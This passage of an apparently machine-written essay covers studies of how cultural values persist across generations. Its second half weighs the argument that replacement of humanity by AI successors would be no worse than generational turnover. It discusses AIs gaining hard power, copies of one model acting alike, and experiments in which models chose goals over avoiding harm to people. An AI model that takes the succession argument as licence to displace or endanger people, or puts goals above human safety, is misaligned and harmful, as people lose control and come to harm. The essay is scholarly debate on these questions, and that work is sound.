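Of the 30 studies, only two had a p-value below .05 under the new method. One links the intensity of the Spanish Inquisition to modern incomes, and the other links the punishment of tricksters in folk tales to how much people trust each other today. The Italian study was not among the 30.

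### Replies to the critics

Voth, who co-wrote the pogrom study, argued in 2020 that Kelly had greatly exaggerated the problem. Kelly had tested the first and simplest regression in each paper, although later ones controlled for much more. In a paper linking Protestantism to education in nineteenth-century Prussia, random maps beat the simplest result 56% of the time but the version with full controls only 1% of the time. Voth also objected that Kelly had chosen the weakest of the pogrom study's five outcomes, votes for the Nazis in 1928. For attacks on synagogues, random maps did better only 2% of the time. Finally, he argued that the standard correction for spatial autocorrelation was good enough.

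Conley and Kelly's paper meets some of these objections. They used regressions with full controls, and the Prussian result still had a p-value of .12. They also found that the standard correction, which Conley devised in 1999, gives too many false positives when neighbouring places are very similar. But they still tested only one outcome per study, and for the pogrom study that outcome was again Nazi votes. Voth's 2% for synagogue attacks comes from Kelly's earlier method, so it doesn't show how that outcome would do under the newer one.

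A high p-value does not show that history had no effect, because with only four blocks of territory to compare, a real effect could easily miss the significance threshold. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove individual studies. They also note that the estimated effects were often unstable. In simplified versions of 27 studies, 18 had at least one region where the effect ran in the opposite direction.

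The pogrom finding holds up best of the four because the study looks at several outcomes, compares towns within one country, and measures hostility to the same group in both periods. The plough finding is weaker because region and distance from the equator alone account for 63% of the differences in plough use between countries. The evidence from immigrants' children helps, but their ancestors' countries also cluster geographically.

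The slave-trade finding is harder to judge. It easily held up with simple trends but not under the full method, in which Conley and Kelly also added controls for three regions around the main cities of western Nigeria. Those controls may explain part of the change. The Italian finding still needs a test of this kind, since self-governing cities could have shared advantages of location with their neighbours.

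### How a trait could outlast family likeness

Families alone could hardly have passed antisemitism down from 1349 to the 1920s, because resemblance to an ancestor shrinks with every generation. Over about 23 generations, even a parent-child correlation of .9 would leave a correlation of only about .09 between the first generation and the last.

Towns can keep their differences much longer than families can, as long as children move towards the average of their own town. If a tenth of children's role models come from outside the town, its gap with the rest of the country may shrink by only about 6% per generation. About a quarter of the gap would remain after 23 generations, so one that was large in 1349 might still be visible. This would also explain why persistence was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, where residents met more outsiders.

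Communities can also keep a norm going by punishing people who break it. If a woman who takes a job loses her neighbours' respect, she may stay at home whatever she and her parents think. The norm could then last for many generations even if children privately disagreed with their parents. Few persistence studies measure such pressure, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Institutions may also have lasting effects on values. Voth describes research by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, who found that people who had lived under communism in East Germany were more in favour of redistribution than West Germans. Younger East Germans are moving towards western views, and full convergence should take one to two generations. But later research found that the east already had lower church attendance, more working women and more Communist voters than the west before 1945.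 Communist rule may therefore have preserved or strengthened older differences as well as creating new ones.

Some patterns last even when the people are replaced. After 1945 the Soviet Union expelled the remaining Germans from what is now Kaliningrad, and Soviet citizens moved in. Yet the industries with the most self-employed people in 2010 were much the same as in 1925. The newcomers could not have learned this from German parents, and Voth thinks the surviving factories and infrastructure are the most likely reason. Self-employment is not a value, but the case shows that a pattern can persist in a place without being passed down through families.

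An attitude can also disappear and return. Ottoman armies devastated parts of Austria on their way to besiege Vienna in 1529 and 1683, and some towns still commemorate the attacks in street names and coats of arms. Voth cites a study by Christian Ochsner and Felix Roesel, who found that these towns were no more right-wing than others during the twentieth century. They moved to the right of other towns after the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005. A study of recent elections alone would seem to show more than three centuries of unbroken hostility, although politicians had in fact revived the memory of the attacks.

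### The cases nobody publishes

Journals probably publish more studies of values that lasted than of values that faded. Voth notes that areas that persecuted many witches might be expected to hold more traditional views of women today, for the same reasons that antisemitism might last, but he knows of no paper showing this. He suspects that the link can't be proven and that null results like this one rarely appear in surveys of the field.

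Researchers also have many combinations to choose from. For example, 20 historical events and 20 modern attitudes make 400 possible pairs. If none had a real connection, about 20 would still pass the usual significance test, and it is easy to think of an explanation for each one afterwards. Voth suggests that researchers register their hypotheses before looking at the data, as many development economists do. He thinks the danger is greatest when the historical cause and the modern outcome are very different.

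Selective publication casts more doubt on how common persistence is than on whether it ever happens. *Persistence* (2023), a review that replicated seven of these studies, found "moderate evidence" that events and values can affect people's descendants several generations later. Most values could still fade. Giuliano and Nunn cite the Polynesian community of Tikopia, which gave up its traditional practices and adopted European customs within one generation. A study that looks only for surviving links with the past would reveal little about such places.

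## Whether human succession sets a standard for AI successors

Some writers on AI argue that people already leave the world to successors who don't share all their values, so leaving it to AI systems whose values differ by about as much should be no worse. Whether this is right depends on how much values change between human generations, and on which kind of change one compares.

### The argument and the replies

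The argument has five steps:

1. Each generation dies, and people with partly different values take its place.
2. Most people accept this and don't regard it as a catastrophe.
3. AI successors would differ from today's people by a similar amount.
4. Whether a successor is biological doesn't matter in itself.
5. So, as far as values are concerned, replacement by AIs would be no worse than ordinary turnover.

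Hanson supports the third step by arguing that human values will change far more than people expect. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If these assumptions hold, our descendants would soon seem alien to us even without AI, and some of us might live to see them in charge.

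He also counts AIs as descendants. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes their descendants' behaviour, which he says has mostly been culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as friendship, inquiry and respect for law, so by this definition AIs carry our genes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objects that this argument is too broad, because it would also apply to any descendants who change through training or natural selection, including human ones.

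The writer Matthew Barnett starts from utilitarianism, which gives no special weight to any species. He argues that the individual values of people alive today will disappear when they die, whoever comes next. He therefore thinks it isn't obvious that replacement by AIs would be much worse than replacement by future humans. His claim concerns only what happens after people alive today are gone, and he says that AIs killing them would be a disaster for them.

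One critic objected to Barnett that the values of successive human generations correlate far more with each other than with those of an arbitrary AI. Barnett replied that real AIs won't be arbitrary, because human data and training methods will shape them. That leaves a factual disagreement about how close AIs' values will be to ours.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the second step instead. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer human values as well as AI values. He doesn't want to lock in today's opinions, and he is uneasy about controlling future people.

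Carlsmith also considers the thought that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them, but he points out that almost any creature is glad to have its values, even one that wants to maximise suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us after thinking it over, as Aristotle might if someone persuaded him that slavery was wrong. People may accept generational change because they expect some of it to be an improvement or because they can't prevent it, but neither is a reason to accept change of any size in any direction.

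### Similarity within lineages

The critic's word "correlate" suggests a first standard, how closely successors resemble their own predecessors. For American party identification, the parent-child slope is about .5 when the children are in their late teens and .23 by the time they are 50. At that rate hardly any family resemblance survives ten generations, so this standard would be easy to meet.

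The closest equivalent for AI comes from distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one teacher. In a test where an AI manager must choose between its goal and avoiding a risk of harm to people, one version avoided the risk 56% of the time and the other 25%. Both then answered science and other knowledge questions unrelated to safety, and the researchers kept only the questions both got right.

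Student models that learned from these answers also picked up their teacher's attitude to harm. The two teachers differed by 31.4 percentage points. Students of one type differed by 27.7 points depending on their teacher, and students of another type by 23.5 points. Dividing the students' gap by the teachers' gap gives the equivalent of a parent-child slope, which is .88 for the first type and .75 for the second.

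These are the two largest gaps among the three types of student. The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, where one type of student showed almost none. The students did not consistently pick up their teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests. So the slope between teacher and student models can be well above the human one or close to zero, depending on the pair and the trait.

Whether a trait passes from one model to another may also depend on how closely related the models are. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a preference for some animal generates only number sequences, and a student model trained on them acquires the same preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Where the preference clearly transferred, the student's probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3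 percentage points if both had started as the same model. It rose by only 0.8 points if they had different starting weights and had been trained on their text in a different order.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning disappeared when the whole model was retrained rather than a small add-on to it, and that it usually faded when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. Tang, Anand and Paulo did find it after retraining a whole model, but that model was very small. A liking for owls is also very different from a moral value.

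Faithfulness to the previous generation's values is a poor standard for succession, because a faithful copy of a harmful teacher is harmful too, and because the first step, from people to AI, matters more than any later one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied something like that first step in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained models on survey answers in which a known share matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats, and the rest matched the view of an opposing group.

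On questions covered in training, the models favored the majority view more heavily than the training data did. Letting them reason before answering removed most of this exaggeration. When children copy adults at random, each view keeps its share in a large society. But if each new model exaggerated the majority view in its predecessor's answers, minority views could vanish within a few generations.

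### What a modest correlation leaves out

A parent-child correlation misses the values that everyone shares, so a low one makes human succession look like a larger loss than it is.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions about what matters. Everyone in a society agrees on 80 of them, such as whether it is bad to torture children, and opinion splits evenly on the other 20. The table compares one parent with three successors. The AI is trained on the parent's opinions on the 20 disputed questions and agrees with the parent on all of them, but it agrees on only half of the 80 questions that everyone else answers the same way.

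| Successor | Matches on 20 disputed questions | Matches on 80 shared questions | Total matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own child, correlation .5 | 15 | 80 | 95 |
| Child of a stranger, correlation 0 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| AI, correlation 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The AI would rank first in a survey limited to disputed questions. The numbers are invented, but real surveys also tend to leave out settled questions.

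Heritability has the same limitation. It reflects only genetic differences between people, so the genes that give nearly everyone a need for company or a fear of pain contribute nothing to it, even though parents almost always pass them on.

### Overlap between whole populations

The succession argument concerns the replacement of everyone, so comparing populations fits it better. On a typical American survey question, the answers of adjacent generations overlap by about 92%, and those of people two generations apart by about 85%.

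Several research groups have put human survey questions to AI models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 106 models with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey on Schwartz's ten basic values. Its distance measure covers both the average answer and how widely answers vary. Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other (0.484).

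The same paper is less alarming about single models. The typical distance between people was 0.527. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.608 from the human average, GPT-5 was 0.974 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505. As an individual, Claude Opus 4.6 would not stand out much. A society made up entirely of its copies would, because individual differences average out among people but not among identical copies.

Other studies find that models' opinions are much closer to people's. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) scores the match between models' opinions and those of people in different countries from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged .862 across countries, and DeepSeek-R1 scored .897 for the United States.

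That American score allows a very rough conversion into generations. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two sets of answers, as a share of the answer scale. Suppose that people's answers have a standard deviation of about 30% of the scale, and that the whole gap is a shift in the average:

gap = (1 − .897) / .30 ≈ 0.34 standard deviations

The median American attitude moves about 0.19 standard deviations in a generation, so the gap equals nearly two generations of ordinary change. This seems to support Hanson and Barnett, but the researchers had the models write out what percentage would choose each answer, so the results may show how much a model knows about Americans rather than how far it agrees with them.

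High agreement can also be an artifact of the scoring method. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten recent models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. Average agreement ranged from .581 to .745, with the highest score going to Claude Opus 4.7, one of two models that tended to choose the middle of the scale. If people spread their answers evenly over an 11-point scale, two people chosen at random would score .67 on average by this method, while a machine that always picked the midpoint would score .75 and so appear to share people's values more closely than people share each other's.

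The way researchers draw answers from a model also affects how close its values appear to people's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) uses a measure on which the United States and Britain are .009 apart and Germany and Iran .069. One Mistral model was .022 from the United States when Libovický sampled its answers many times, a gap typical of two Western countries. When he took only its single most likely answer, the distance was .188. Even with sampling, the model's answers to different questions were not correlated in the way people's are. People concerned about social justice, for example, are often also concerned about the environment. Libovický tested small, older models, but the newer studies face the same choices about method.

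Population overlap is the best survey measure for judging succession. In the results so far, the gap between AI and human answers ranges from smaller than the gap between some pairs of Western countries to larger than the gap between any two countries, so these results can't yet show whether AI successors would meet the human standard.

### Speed of drift

Hanson's case depends heavily on human values drifting quickly in the future. If values changed fifty times as quickly as they have since 1972, thirty years would bring fifty generations' worth of change. If the direction varied at random, the typical attitude would shift by about 1.3 standard deviations (0.19 × √50), and the overlap between one generation and the next would fall from 92% to about 50%. If all the change went one way, almost no overlap would remain.

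The surveys offer little support for a speed-up of that size. They cover one period of moderate growth, in which some attitudes changed quickly and others hardly changed, so growth alone can't determine how fast attitudes change. They don't rule one out either, because nobody has surveyed a society whose economy grows fifty times as fast.

Zhang and colleagues report that successive models from the same family have different value profiles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 stayed at similar distances from the human average (1.08, 0.95 and 0.97), but their order of priorities changed, and universalism replaced self-direction among GPT-5's top three. The researchers don't report the change in standard deviations of human opinion, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of 0.19. Some of the change is also deliberate, so it doesn't count as value drift, which means change that nobody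 chose.

Leftovers from earlier training are one likely source of real drift. Liu, Xu and colleagues gave models a political leaning and then tried to remove it with balanced data. Training the models again on example answers worked, but a common alternative, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, left most of the leaning in place. In Tang and Yen's experiment, similar training made students of the harm-accepting teacher more careful, but still less careful than students of the original teacher.

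Hanson doubts that clock time matters, as opposed to how much the creatures involved experience. But clock time matters a good deal for people alive during the change, because a slow change leaves them time to argue, vote and adapt. Speed is therefore a sensible standard for judging a transition, but not for judging its outcome, since a slow drift could still end somewhere terrible.

### The baseline that all humans share

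The last standard is whether successors keep what nearly all people have in common, represented by the 80 shared questions in the table. No survey gives a percentage for this, but on average, parents and children in Switzerland and Germany ranked kindness first and power last, as did Polish children.

Hanson doubts that the shared part is fixed. In an exchange that Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson's opponent suggests that core values such as experiencing happiness have changed little, and that human biology may limit what people can want in a way that doesn't apply to AI. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that human values could eventually change to any degree.

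The evidence on families and populations fits his opponent's view somewhat better, at least for people with ordinary human bodies. Even the fastest recorded changes in American values, such as the acceptance of same-sex marriage, left most of what people want from life unchanged. It is harder to judge whether values persist over thousands of years, because we have ancient writings but no ancient surveys. If people one day redesign their own brains, biology will no longer do much to limit how far values can change.

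For AI, the harm-avoidance test is closer to this baseline than an opinion survey is. Before any special training, Tang and Yen's main teacher chose the option that served its goal 92% of the time when only property was at risk. When people might come to harm, it avoided that option 51% of the time. It clearly gave people more weight than objects, but in about half the cases that wasn't enough to change its choice. We can't tell how far below the human level this is without results for human managers on the same scenarios.

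This is the right standard for the main worry about AI successors, which is that they may not care about anything we would recognise as good. Political differences like those we might have with our grandchildren are a smaller worry. Barnett would object that the standard favours human values from the start. But he also values sentience and well-being, and whether AIs would protect those depends on whether they keep that part of the baseline.

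### Why survey answers may not show what a model would do with power

A survey records what a model writes when nothing depends on the answer. Economists distinguish such stated preferences from revealed preferences, which show in real choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives a reason to expect such a gap, since models learn from text by people who often don't act on the values they state.

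In *AI Revealed Preferences*, twenty models chose between tasks they then had to perform. All twenty had similar preferences and tended to choose requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. These choices are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire, but they are still weak evidence of how a model would treat people who could no longer stop it.

Models may also have been trained on the survey questions. Wightman and colleagues chose the European survey partly because the World Values Survey and its published results have probably been in training data for years. A model could then repeat the usual answer without being inclined to act on it.

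Models' answers also changed when Zhang and colleagues had them respond as people under economic, social or other pressure. Power was among the values that shifted most easily, while universalism and benevolence barely moved. That is mildly encouraging, but the models were only responding to written descriptions of pressure.

People's survey answers have the same weakness, and nobody would give a stranger absolute power because of good answers. But human successors share power among billions of people with varied values, who restrain one another through laws and elections. Hanson expects legal and social incentives to restrain AIs as well. Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes this too much for granted, because those incentives may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that AIs need not act as a bloc, any more than clever people do. But copies of one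 model are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time, and Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than the people of any single country.

### If AI made human transmission more exact

These comparisons assume that families will keep passing down values as imperfectly as they always have. AI might change that, because parents could give a child a tutor or companion that explains the family's views every day and patiently answers objections.

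A tutor could make children much more like their parents even if it only told them their parents' views. In the American survey of 1988, the part of the correlation between mothers' and children's party that ran through children's beliefs about their mothers' party was about .36, partly because many of those beliefs were wrong. If every child knew their mother's party and followed her as readily as before, it would be .51. A tutor that also persuaded children could raise it further, and at .9 per generation, a family's likeness would still be strong after five generations.

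Families that could keep their values so exactly might hold AI successors to a much stricter standard than today's. They would also have a real choice about whether to accept ordinary turnover for the first time, which would test the second step of the succession argument. Many might still accept it, since few American parents say it is very important that their children share their politics.

If families passed on their values more exactly, society would not necessarily be more stable. In Bisin and Verdier's model, small minorities grow because their parents try harder to pass on their trait. If AI halved the burden of trying, both groups' chances of passing on their trait directly would double, and the 10% minority in the earlier example would grow to 17.2% in one generation instead of 13.6%. A single tutor for all children could instead make them more alike, whatever their parents believed.

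Exact transmission of values would also preserve mistakes. Vaisey estimates that American attitudes towards interracial marriage changed mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. If the younger cohorts had copied their parents' views, most of that change would not have happened.
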